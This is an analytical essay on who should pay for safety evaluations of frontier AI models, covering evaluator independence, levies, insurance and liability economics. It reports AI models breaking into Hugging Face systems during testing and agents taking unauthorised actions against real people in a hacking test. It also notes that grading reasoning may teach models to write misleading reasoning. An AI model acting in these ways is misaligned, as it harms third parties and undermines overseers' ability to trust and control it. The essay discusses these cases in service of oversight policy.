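Many evaluations need people for comparison. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, pays programmers at least 50 dollars an hour to do a task, times them, and then checks whether a model can do it too. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least 8,000 dollars at that rate. Lee doubts that METR could easily find experienced programmers for such work, since many would have to leave their jobs to do it.

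METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. At METR's minimum pay rate, one human attempt at each of the other 26 would cost about 10,000 dollars if they all took eight hours, and 39,000 if they all took 30. Those are small sums for a research organisation, so the shortage of willing and qualified people probably matters more than their wages.

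Permanent staff are a larger expense. An evaluator that checks a developer's safety arguments needs people who understand how the newest models work, and those people could usually work for the developer instead. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR competes directly with AI companies for talent, and that its recruitment depends partly on fundraising because pay at those companies is soaring. A small developer would have to hire such specialists in the same market, while a large one already employs them.

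Laboratory studies of biological risk are harder to price. To test whether a beginner could follow a model's answers in a laboratory, researchers can recruit untrained people, randomly assign them to use either the model or ordinary internet searches, and compare how many complete a harmless substitute for the dangerous procedure. If 100 people took part for 20 hours a week over eight weeks, at 25 dollars an hour, their pay would come to 400,000 dollars, before the cost of the laboratory, materials and supervisors. The participants are no longer beginners at the end, so the researchers need new ones to test the next model.

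Evaluators also have to contain the models they test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened the security of its evaluations. An isolated and closely watched test environment costs a small organisation about as much as a large one. Testing a dangerous capability cheaply, without such an environment, could cause the kind of incident the laws aim to prevent.

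### Audits and paperwork

Outside audits vary so much in the work they involve that a single price would mean little. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine a system for a limited time, while at the highest they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them.

A developer can reduce the cost of evaluation by asking outsiders to review its tests instead of repeating them. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them further, as a malicious user might, to see whether they could become dangerously skilled in biology or hacking. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, this took so many resources that the company asked outside assessors only to review its methods and results, which took several weeks. Such a review can find a badly designed experiment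 but is less likely to find an ability that the company's own experiments missed.

It is easier to list the legal and reporting work than to estimate what it costs. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, a large developer must write a framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also keep unredacted copies of its published documents for five years. If an employee raises a concern anonymously, the company must provide monthly updates on its investigation.

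This legal work probably costs less than the testing, and the laws reduce the cost in some ways. In California, a developer can include its transparency report in the longer technical document that it publishes with a model anyway. New York will let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state regulator approves that rule. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* says a single compliance programme for both states is feasible if it allows for differences such as New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Most of the legal work therefore comes with the first state.

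Legislators in California and New York also dropped independent audits, which may have been the most expensive requirement. An earlier version of SB 53 required them from 2030, and New York's original act required one every year.

### The same bill for different companies

Five million dollars a year for testing, audit and reporting would pay for twelve specialists at 250,000 dollars each and leave 2 million for computing, laboratory work, auditors and lawyers. That total cost is an assumption, though it fits Cottier's rough estimate.

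Anthropic had revenue of 17 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be 68 billion dollars.

| Company | Revenue in a year | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion | 0.007% |
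| A company at the state laws' threshold | $500 million | 1% |
| A start-up | $20 million | 25% |

The same bill takes a share of the start-up's revenue 3,400 times as large as Anthropic's.

A company with high revenue can still lose money. Anthropic made an operating loss of 567 million dollars in the same quarter, and three months' share of the assumed bill, 1.25 million dollars, would have added about 0.2 per cent to that loss. Anthropic could have paid, but with money from investors or lenders rather than from profit. Some companies with little revenue can also pay this way. The laboratory in the earlier comparison sells nothing but spends 1.2 billion dollars a year, and the full bill of 5 million would be 0.4 per cent of that. A company's ability to pay therefore depends on its cash and its access to investors as well as its revenue.

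Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing to train a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations costs 70 million dollars. The assumed evaluation bill is about 7 per cent of that, and a smaller share of development costs once salaries and earlier experiments are included. This supports Belfield's claim that compliance would cost a small fraction of development. Any start-up that trains such a model has already found far more money than its evaluation requires. The cost argument for exempting small frontier developers is therefore weaker than the comparison with revenue suggests.

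The argument from resources works better for companies that adapt other people's models. The start-up in the earlier comparison spent under 100,000 dollars on fine-tuning. If a regulator made it run PaperBench eight times, the 76,000-dollar bill could nearly double the cost of its model. The state laws do not require this of a small developer, but a future law that gave every developer the same testing duties might.

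Belfield also expected frontier training runs only once or twice a year, but releases now come more often than that. In 2026 AISI tested at least four OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra). These may not all have come from separate large training runs, but each needed testing. The annual cost of evaluation therefore depends on how often a company releases models as well as how many it trains from scratch.

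Delay may be one of the largest costs, and it grows with the company. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 1.3 billion dollars a week. If a new model raised that by one per cent, each extra week of testing before release would cost the company about 13 million dollars, more than twice the assumed annual bill. Testers have complained to Axios that some of them now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks, and the cost of delay may help explain why. A start-up loses much less revenue in a week, but one that is waiting to release its first product may run out of cash.

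### When the developer pays

Being able to pay for an evaluation does not by itself mean a company should. Whoever pays, the arrangement affects how far people can trust the results, mainly because it affects who chooses the evaluator.

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to test its own models. Its staff know the system, can use as much computing as the company allows and need no contract. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, holds that outside assessments can complement internal testing but cannot replace it. But the company chooses the testers and the tests, and a bad result delays its product. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, considers self-assessment insufficient.

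A developer can instead hire an outside evaluator. OpenAI compensates its assessors with money or subsidised computing and does not tie payment to a favourable result, according to Stan Ventures. It also reviews their drafts before publication to remove confidential or dangerous information, but says it does not do so to influence the conclusions. These terms remove the most direct incentive to favour the developer, but the evaluator still wants the next contract. With only five to ten American firms at the frontier, losing one customer could cost an evaluator a large part of its income.

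METR avoids this by refusing payment from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its rules on donations appear to have tightened. Barnes once said METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but METR now says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies.

METR refuses money from the companies but is still not fully independent. They give it large numbers of free tokens, which it uses for general research as well as evaluations, and Barnes concedes that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". A company that disliked a report could stop providing them. METR also depends on donors, and the amount they give limits how many researchers it can hire. Donations and free tokens can support one respected organisation, but it would be hard to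 provide every developer with an annual audit this way.

Compulsory audits also create a new kind of customer who needs a certificate and may not care how thorough the work is. In October 2026 the legal researcher Charlie Bullock criticised Anthropic's draft federal bill because it would require independent auditors without having the government license them. In remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in his newsletter, thezvi, Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Bullock had called the bill "pretty reasonable" overall and welcomed its better provisions on auditors' access to information.

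Suppose one auditor charges 3 million dollars and spends six weeks testing a model without its safeguards, while another charges 500,000 and mostly reads documents. If both reports satisfy the law, a developer that chooses the first auditor pays six times as much and is more likely to receive bad news. A careful company might still choose the first, but its competitors could avoid the expense. Bullock asks whether Anthropic would trust its rivals to choose well.

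The warning is a prediction, since the first compulsory audits in Illinois are still more than a year away. Reputation may make the predicted outcome less likely, because investors and large customers may give little weight to a report from an auditor they have never heard of. But reputation helps less when outsiders cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, which is likely in a field with few agreed standards.

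Bullock regards licensing as the bare minimum. The FRONTIER Act would require licences for the organisations that check the very largest developers. Licensing can exclude incompetent auditors, and the government can withdraw a licence, but the developer still chooses among the licensed auditors. Licensed accountants have failed under the same conditions. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while Enron was also paying it for consulting.

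Other remedies deal with the relationship between evaluators and developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose conflicts of interest and accept limits on their financial ties. Its lead author, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Anthropic's June framework suggests that evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job with a developer. It would generally let them publish criticism, as long as they protected confidential information.

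Anthropic also proposes a remedy for "evaluator shopping", its term for a company seeking out the least demanding evaluator. Government agencies could rate evaluators on published criteria, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. This would address Bullock's objection more directly than licensing, because auditors would gain no customers by being lenient. The scheme needs an agency that can recognise good work. It also needs a fair number of qualified evaluators, since a random draw among three organisations offers little choice and might send hacking specialists to judge a biological risk. Anthropic's framework also mentions licensing as an idea to explore, but Bullock found no licensing in the company's later bill.

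### Levies, pooled funds and public money

Under a levy, developers pay for oversight but don't choose who carries it out. New York's amended RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid an assessment. The assessment helps cover the running costs of the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois also requires a fee with its yearly disclosure statement, according to Mondaq.

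The developer cannot choose the regulator or withhold payment after an unwelcome finding. But the two levies pay for officials who receive and review reports, not for independent tests of the models. In Illinois the company pays the fee and also hires its own auditor, so the conflict of interest remains in the detailed checking. The New York office will also collect its assessments from only a few companies. If one of them moved its work out of the state, the others or taxpayers would have to make up the difference.

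A levy can also solve the problem of fixed costs, because a legislature can set it as a share of revenue. At 0.05 per cent, Anthropic would pay 34 million dollars a year at its third-quarter revenue rate, a company at the 500-million revenue threshold would pay 250,000, and the start-up with 20 million in revenue would pay 10,000. The regulator could spend the money where the risk was greatest, including on tests of a small developer's model. None of the three state laws creates such a levy. They exempt small developers from the expensive work, and nobody else pays for it.

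With a pooled industry fund, several developers pay into a common account that supports evaluators. Anthropic suggests such a fund as one way to keep evaluators financially independent of any single company. This is an improvement on a direct contract because an evaluator that criticises one contributor does not lose its whole income. If the developers control the fund's board, they can still prefer evaluators who suit them all, for example by avoiding any that recommend slower releases. Independent trustees or a public agency running the fund would reduce that danger. Contributions would also have to be compulsory, or a company that disliked scrutiny could leave and let the others pay.

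Public funding makes an evaluator most independent of the companies. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world. AISI can plan a test like Zero Energy over several months without first finding a customer for it. Anthropic accepts in its framework that government evaluators might eventually supplement or replace private ones.

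A government that funds evaluations may want its AI industry to grow, and so be reluctant to publish bad news about it. The British announcement of AISI's findings also calls AI central to the government's plans for national renewal. Public evaluators have to hire from the same expensive pool of specialists as METR. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary, so public funding does not by itself give an evaluator the right to examine a model.

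Public funding can also prevent duplicate spending when several groups need the same results. Hugging Face describes how a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model because none of them publishes results detailed enough for the others to use. A public evaluator could run it once and release the full records, except where these would help an attacker. SB 53 provides for similar sharing through CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for research and safety testing, though the work depends on the legislature funding it.

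Public bodies can also test models whose developers will neither pay a levy nor hire an evaluator. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was less capable at hacking than the leading American models.

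## Whether greater wealth justifies heavier duties

Large developers can afford to evaluate their models, but their wealth justifies a duty only if combined with a further principle. Supporters could use any of three. The first is that it may be fair for richer companies to carry more of the burden. The second is that testing small firms' models may cost more than the harm it prevents. The third is that small firms may be unable to comply, in which case the duty would achieve nothing. Lawyers and economists have argued over versions of these principles for decades, mostly about pollution, workplace safety and accidents. They have also developed an argument for the opposite conclusion, that companies with little money need advance rules the most.

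### Fairness

Most countries tax high incomes at higher rates, partly because a thousand dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. This reasoning is harder to apply to companies, because a company's costs fall on its shareholders, staff and customers, some of whom are not rich.

A developer's ability to pay helps decide who should fund evaluation, but not which models need it. A rich company's wealth is as good a reason to charge it for testing a small developer's model as for testing its own. A levy set as a share of revenue would fully satisfy the principle that companies should contribute according to their ability to pay, without exempting small developers from testing.

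A better version of the argument appeals to profit. A company that earns money by exposing other people to a risk should pay to control that risk, just as a factory should pay to clean up its own smoke. This ties the duty to something the company does. But the principle applies to small companies too, in proportion to what they earn. The state laws also use gross revenue rather than profit. And the principle doesn't cover a developer that gives a dangerous model away and earns nothing from it.

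Courts have faced a similar question about punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. American juries could traditionally take the defendant's wealth into account. Abraham and Jeffries (1989), in *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law*, argue that they should not, because wealth is irrelevant to deterrence. Suppose a developer saves 5 million dollars by skipping a compulsory evaluation, and the state catches half of those who do so. Any fine above 10 million makes skipping the evaluation unprofitable on average, for rich and poor companies alike, provided they can pay. Abraham and Jeffries also consider wealth an improper basis for retribution, because it invites juries to punish defendants for who they are rather than for what they did.

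Abraham and Jeffries's objection applies only in part, because a duty to test a model is not a punishment. The state laws also depend partly on conduct, since they apply only to companies that train frontier models. But two companies that train identical models can have very different duties because their revenues differ. Given Abraham and Jeffries's distinction between status and conduct, supporters of the revenue threshold need to explain why status should affect duties when the conduct is the same.

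Wealth can matter to deterrence in some cases. *Tort Damages* (Arlen 1998), a survey of the economic literature, considers people who dislike risk and cannot buy insurance. Uncertainty burdens them on top of the payment they expect to make. They would therefore be too cautious if they had to pay for the whole loss under strict liability, which makes injurers pay for harm however careful they were. A founder whose savings are all in one company may be in this position. Arlen thinks many corporations are probably indifferent to risk, though the survey refers to the earlier article *Should Defendants' Wealth Matter?* (1992) for cases in which they are not. At most, this supports lower damages for some small developers, not an exemption from tests.

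Many economists also object to using safety rules to redistribute money. A safety rule that is stricter for the rich weakens their incentive to earn, as heavier taxes do, but it also leads some firms to take too much care and others too little. A government that wants to move money from rich companies to poor ones can usually do it more efficiently through taxes.

Finally, fairness between developers is only part of the matter, because other people bear the risk, and someone injured by a model's misuse is no better off because the developer was small. An agency within the US Small Business Administration boasts that its work on exemptions has saved small firms billions of dollars. Legal Planet (2021), an environmental law blog, points out that the regulations were meant to protect consumers, investors and the environment, all of which the same exemptions harm.

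### When a rule costs more than it prevents

The argument from efficiency is more exact. In *Does Size Matter?*, the law professor Bradford asks when a generally worthwhile rule should exempt small firms. Bradford first observes that complying with a rule usually involves a fixed cost, while the rule's benefit usually grows with the amount of activity it covers. A chimney filter costs about the same however much smoke passes through it, but it prevents more harm at a busy factory.

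Let *q* be the size of the firm, *h* the harm that the rule prevents for each unit of size, *F* the fixed cost of complying and *c* the additional cost for each unit. Covering the firm is worthwhile when the harm prevented exceeds the total cost:

*hq* > *F* + *cq*

If *h* is larger than *c*, this rearranges to:

*q* > *F* / (*h* − *c*)

Firms below that size should be exempt. If *h* is no larger than *c*, the rule is not worth applying to anyone.

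Suppose a filter costs a factory 100,000 dollars a year, plus 2 dollars for each ton of pollution it handles, and prevents 12 dollars of harm per ton. Each ton filtered yields a net benefit of 10 dollars, so the filter breaks even at 10,000 tons a year. A factory that emits 6,000 tons would spend 112,000 dollars to prevent 72,000 dollars of harm, a loss of 40,000. One that emits 15,000 tons would spend 130,000 dollars to prevent 180,000 dollars of harm, a gain of 50,000. Exempting factories that emit less than 10,000 tons therefore makes society better off. The owner's ability to pay doesn't affect this calculation, so a small factory should be exempt even if a billionaire owns it.

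Bradford's review of the evidence mostly supports the assumption about fixed costs. One study he cites estimated that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent 6,975 dollars per employee on federal regulation in 2000, about 60 per cent more than larger firms. Such figures often come from the firms themselves, which have a reason to exaggerate. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) used a formal model to show that when compliance has economies of scale, lighter rules for small firms can, in certain circumstances, make some people better off and nobody worse off. The model treats regulation as a tax on harmful output. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) points out that it also assumes the government can observe how productive each firm is.

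The law professor Richard Pierce attacked special treatment for small firms in a 1998 article, *Small is Not Beautiful*. By Bradford's account, Pierce argued that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harms that regulation is meant to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Bradford replies that this changes the size of the best exemption but does not remove it. Even if small factories pollute more per ton of output, the harm they cause shrinks towards zero as their output does, while the fixed cost of regulation stays the same, so below some size the cost must exceed the harm.

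This reply is correct for factories, but it depends on the harm approaching zero as the firm gets smaller, which is doubtful for some frontier AI risks. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, one user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the damage has no obvious connection to the developer's revenue.

Suppose an evaluation costs 5 million dollars and leads the developer to fix a weakness that could have allowed a billion-dollar disaster. If the fix lowers the chance of the disaster from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, it prevents 10 million dollars of expected harm. The net gain is 5 million dollars whatever the firm's size, even if it has no revenue. If the cost of complying rises slightly with size, the net gain is smallest for the largest firms.

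Chilson makes the same point informally in *More on SB 53*, a commentary written while California's bill was before the legislature. Chilson argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when its developer is a lean start-up. Chilson doubts that the law is worth its cost for companies of any size, but thinks that a legislature worried about capabilities has no principled reason to exempt developers by revenue. To Chilson, the exemption looks like a concession made to build a political coalition.

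The one percentage point in this example is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. At half a point, the evaluation only breaks even. At a tenth of a point, it costs 5 million dollars to save one million, and the state should not require it of anyone, rich or poor. Nobody can measure such small changes in the chance of an event that has never happened. An evaluation also prevents harm only if the developer acts on the findings. A legislator might reasonably guess that testing a weak model barely changes the risk, but that would be a reason to exempt weak models, including those of very large companies.

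Most developers probably create harm of both kinds. Some of it grows with the number of users, such as the damage when a widely used model fails, and some of it does not. If *A* is the expected harm that an evaluation prevents regardless of size, covering the firm is worthwhile when:

*q* > (*F* − *A*) / (*h* − *c*)

Suppose again that the fixed cost is 5 million dollars, and that each million users adds 100,000 dollars of prevented harm after variable costs. The break-even size is 50 million users if *A* is zero and 20 million if *A* is 3 million dollars. If *A* reaches 5 million dollars, the evaluation's benefits cover its costs at any size, and there is no case for an exemption. People who disagree about exempting small developers are therefore largely disagreeing about how big *A* is.

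Bradford's advice on measuring size resembles that of Bommasani and colleagues, who would match a threshold to its purpose. He recommends measuring whatever increases the rule's benefits, such as hours worked for a minimum wage. He would accept a substitute, such as sales, if it closely followed the right measure and was easier to check. Revenue is a poor substitute for capability, since a developer with no revenue can have a very capable model. Bradford notes a similar small exception in a footnote. Lifts for disabled people normally do more good in a busy building than in one that two people enter each day, but not if both are disabled.

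Under British workplace safety law, a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. The employer divides the cost by the benefit, without accounting for its own wealth, and compares the result with a "disproportion factor". In the example above, the evaluation costs half of what it saves and would easily pass. Because the test deliberately favours safety, the evaluation would still pass at a cost of 15 million dollars if the factor were 2.

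### When a useful developer gives up

In the cases so far, the firm has always complied. But Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards found in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, a statistical study of American industries, that small firms seem to struggle more as regulation grows. A small developer that cannot afford a 5 million dollar evaluation may abandon its model. Society then loses the model's benefits but also avoids all of its risk, including the risk that would have remained after an evaluation.

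Two hypothetical developers each have a 3 per cent chance of causing a billion-dollar disaster, which an evaluation would cut to 2 per cent. The first developer's work is worth 80 million dollars to society after its ordinary costs, perhaps because hospitals use its model to find drugs. The second makes a chatbot slightly different from existing ones, worth 12 million. The table shows each developer's value to society, in millions of dollars, after subtracting the expected harm and the cost of any evaluation.

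| What happens | Drug-discovery developer | Chatbot developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is exempt and does not test | 80 − 30 = 50 | 12 − 30 = −18 |
| The developer tests | 80 − 20 − 5 = 55 | 12 − 20 − 5 = −13 |
| The developer gives up | 0 | 0 |

A compulsory evaluation produces a net gain of 5 million dollars if the drug-discovery developer carries it out, but a net loss of 50 million if the developer gives up instead. If the legislature does not know which will happen, the rule is worthwhile only when the chance of giving up is below 5 in 55, or about 9 per cent. For the chatbot developer, by contrast, giving up is the best result, because its expected harm exceeds its value whether or not it tests.

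This gives supporters of an exemption their best argument from resources. A rule that passes a simple cost-benefit test can still do damage by driving out a few valuable firms. But supporters have to show that the developers the rule would drive out are worth more than the risks they create. Bradford says that an exemption is not justified merely because regulation would put small firms out of business. If closing costs society less than complying does, and less than the harm the rule prevents, the firm should close. Bradford also quotes Brock and Evans's complaint that lighter rules can preserve inefficient small businesses.

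Kaplow extends the point with a model in which firms differ in productivity and cause harm even when they obey the rules. When regulation raises costs, the least productive firms leave the industry. These firms do the least good for each unit of harm, so their departure can count as a benefit of the rule. In theory, even a regulation that made no product safer could be worth having if it closed an industry that did more harm than good. Kaplow also finds that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a larger exemption, although politicians usually assume they do.

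In Kaplow's model, the least productive firms are the least valuable to society. This need not hold in AI, where a small developer may be short of money because it cannot charge for most of the good it does, as when it publishes its research or gives away an AI model. If investors could collect the full 80 million dollars that the drug-discovery developer is worth, they would advance 5 million for an evaluation. If they cannot, the developer may give up even though everyone would be better off if it tested and continued.

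A grant would deal with this better than an exemption. In the table, paying for the drug-discovery developer's evaluation yields 55 million rather than 50 million, less the cost of raising and administering the grant. Officials would find it hard to tell valuable developers from worthless ones, but a legislature that exempts all small developers makes the same judgement without examining any of them.

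A small firm can also combine with others. Bradford gives the example of five identical firms that would each spend 100 to comply with a rule and each prevent only 90 of harm. Separately, all five seem to deserve an exemption. If they merged at a cost of 50, the new firm could comply for 350 and prevent 450 of harm, leaving a net gain of 50. A small AI developer might similarly sell its model to a company that already has a testing team. Bradford counts any loss of competition as part of the cost of merging, and that loss could be large in an industry with so few firms at the frontier.

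### Duties that a developer cannot meet

Bommasani and colleagues consider regulation proportionate when its burden matches the risk and organisations have the resources to comply. They mention an American labour law that exempts businesses with less than 500,000 dollars in annual revenue from its record-keeping duties. The resource condition reflects an old principle in moral philosophy that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

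The principle is weaker than it sounds when applied to frontier models, because no one has to train one. The duty to test applies only to companies that do. A company that cannot afford the test can still comply by not training the model or by building a less capable one. Likewise, an airline that cannot pay for maintenance is not entitled to fly without it. A duty that is too expensive for a firm therefore stops the activity, and whether that is good depends on the comparison in the table above.

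Feasibility matters more when the obstacle is something other than money. A developer might be willing to pay but find that every qualified evaluator is busy, or that the test requires classified weapons information that only a government holds. Then the state ought to help, give the developer more time or change the duty. But these obstacles do not depend only on size, since even a company with 68 billion dollars of revenue cannot test for a danger if nobody knows how.

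A developer that cannot manage the full duty can often manage part of it. Bradford imagines a disability access rule that requires lifts, flashing alarms and Braille signs in large buildings, only the alarms and signs in medium-sized ones, and only the signs in small ones. The tiers in the state laws work similarly. Bradford adds that even the cheapest tier isn't worth enforcing below some size. That again assumes that the benefit is smaller for smaller firms, but a single report of a stolen model could be very valuable whatever the size of the firm that sends it.

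Legal Planet, citing research by RAND, notes that regulators find it harder to enforce rules against small firms and that these firms comply less often. A regulator with ten inspectors can get to know five large laboratories, but it may not hear about a small one until something goes wrong. If half of all small developers ignored a duty to test, the rule would produce half the benefit, and those who complied would bear costs that their rivals avoided. This is a stronger reason to concentrate inspections on large developers than to exempt small ones from the law, because employees can still report breaches of a duty that inspectors rarely check, and courts can still enforce it.

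### Developers with little to lose

In ordinary accident law, the threat of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful. That threat weakens when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay a judgment in full "judgment-proof".

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) models an injurer who spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as care rises, and an accident causes a loss of *L*. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But an injurer with assets of *y*, where *y* is less than *L*, can lose only *y*. If it is indifferent to risk, it will minimise *x* + *p(x)y* instead, and so will take too little care. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a liability of $100,000 as a liability of $30,000.

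A developer worth 50 million dollars could pay only 5 per cent of the damage if its model caused a billion-dollar disaster. The 5-million-dollar evaluation would reduce society's expected loss by 10 million dollars, but it would reduce the developer's expected payment by only one per cent of 50 million, or 500,000 dollars, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it. Such a developer would also be too willing to train the model, since the 3 per cent risk costs society 30 million dollars in expectation and the developer only 1.5 million.

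These figures assume strict liability. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company that took proper care pays nothing. If a court would treat the evaluation as part of proper care, a developer that tests removes its entire liability instead of a third of it. The table compares what three developers would save in expected damages with the evaluation's $5 million cost.

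| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it pay the developer to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | No |
| $200 million | $2 million | $6 million | Only under negligence |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $30 million | Yes, under both |

The break-even point is 500 million dollars of assets under strict liability and about 167 million under negligence. With these invented numbers, a large developer would test its model without any special law, to protect itself from lawsuits, and a small one would not. A statute that requires only large developers to evaluate their models would then apply to the companies that need it least. The example assumes that courts would hold a developer responsible when a stranger misused its model, which is far from certain. If courts would not, the threat of damages would deter nobody,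 and a testing law would be equally necessary for developers of every size.

Kaplow notices the same irony in other fields. Regulators often exempt small firms, even though a standard reason for regulating is that lawsuits against such firms are weak. Dangerous work may also move to firms that have little to lose. Kaplow cites a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins that found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries exposed to liability.

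The argument applies to assets, and low revenue does not reliably indicate low assets. A laboratory that has raised several billion dollars and sells nothing has a great deal to lose. Even a start-up with little cash may be worth hundreds of millions to its founders, who would lose their shares if it went bankrupt. Lawsuits deter developers least when they have a cheap but dangerous model and no valuable business around it.

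#### Insurance and other remedies

One reply is that the government could require insurance instead of evaluation. An insurer would pay victims what the developer could not, and the premium would make the developer pay for the risk it creates. Small developers rarely have reason to buy enough cover voluntarily. If the 50-million-dollar developer insured itself for a billion, for example, 95 per cent of the premium would go towards losses it would not have paid if uninsured.

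Compulsory insurance works well in Shavell's model if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Full cover for the billion-dollar disaster would cost at least 30 million dollars without an evaluation and 20 million with one, so the developer would spend 5 million on testing to save 10 million in premiums. If the insurer cannot observe the developer's care, the premium is the same either way, and the fully insured developer has no financial reason to be careful. This is worse than having no insurance, when the developer at least risked its own 50 million. An insurer could solve this by requiring an evaluation before it offered cover, but the small developer would then still have to pay for an evaluation, required by the insurer rather than the state.

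Real insurance also costs more than the expected claims. Franzoni (2025) reports in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* that the extra charge is often 30 to 40 per cent. If that is a share of expected claims, the developer that tests would pay 26 to 28 million dollars for cover, more than half of everything it owns. Many small developers would leave the field. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that financial requirements like this can undesirably keep out parties with few assets.

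A government could instead require a company to hold enough assets before it carries on a dangerous activity. This would ban small developers from the frontier, whereas the state laws exempt them. Shavell objects that such a rule excludes too many companies. A chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of damage but have expected losses of only $100,000, because accidents are rare. An owner who could easily pay the $100,000 should be able to run the plant, even without several million dollars in assets.

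Shavell also considers making parent companies liable and using criminal penalties. Prison can deter someone who has no money to lose, though it is expensive for society. Direct safety regulation avoids the problem of limited assets because a company must take precautions before any harm occurs. But its effectiveness depends on how well the regulator understands the activity. It also leaves too many companies in a risky business, since a company that follows the rules does not pay for the harm that remains. Shavell concludes that no single remedy is enough and that a combination would probably be best.

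#### The limits of large companies

Large developers cannot always be relied on to pay damages either. Shavell notes that liability for contaminated food, dangerous drugs or the release of toxic substances could exhaust the assets of even a large enterprise. Some defendants that could pay also try to avoid paying. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, from the Michigan Law Review, quotes legal scholars who describe an "unprecedented number" of defendants using bankruptcy to deal with mass lawsuits, many of them in no financial distress.

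How much this matters depends on the size of the disaster. A company with 100 billion dollars of assets could pay for a billion-dollar accident a hundred times. If its model helped cause a pandemic that did a trillion dollars of damage, it could pay for only a tenth of it. A precaution that lowered the chance of the pandemic by one percentage point would save society 10 billion dollars in expectation, but the company only one billion. The company would still have ample reason to run a 5-million-dollar evaluation. It would have much less reason to postpone a profitable model if the evaluation went badly and the delay cost 2 billion. Fear of lawsuits might therefore lead large developers to test their models without making them act on the results.

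## What developers know that regulators do not

A developer can release a model despite a worrying test result, and people outside the company may never find out. Supporters of special rules for large developers often start from this information asymmetry. The strength of their argument depends on what outsiders do not know and whether they could learn it by testing the models themselves.

### What public testing can reveal

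Once a company has released a model, anyone can buy access to it, try to get past its safeguards and publish the results. These testers can learn only some of what the developer knows.

| What the developer knows or can find out | Can outsiders learn it by testing released models? |
|---|---|
| How it trained a model, and on what data | Hardly at all |
| What a released model can do | Largely, though safeguards may hide dangerous abilities |
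| What its unreleased models can do | No |
| How its own staff use its models | No |
| Which safeguards have failed | Only weaknesses that still exist in the public product |
| Incidents during testing or internal use | No, unless a victim notices and speaks up |

Training methods leave few traces that a tester could recognise. *Anthropic Risk Report*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, lists several practices that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. In one, the company exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. This may teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which would make the reasoning poorer evidence of how the model reaches its decisions. A tester cannot tell from the reasoning whether this has happened.

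Outsiders have no access to unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees who used the most capable one reported that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often overestimate such gains. Outsiders could not check it even roughly, because they did not have the model.

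Outsiders can test some safeguards but not others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, mentions a gap that Anthropic overlooked for eleven months in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. In principle, an outside biologist or chemist could have found the gap by sending the right question. But no outsider could have found a fault in the systems that monitor Anthropic's own agents, because those systems run only inside the company.

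### From private information to a duty

A person who knows of a danger to others and can easily warn them should do so. Someone selling a car they know has faulty brakes must tell the buyer, especially if the buyer could not have found the fault by looking. A frontier developer with evidence that its model endangers the public is in a similar position. The public cannot get the evidence elsewhere, and the burden of publishing it is small compared with the harm that publication might prevent.

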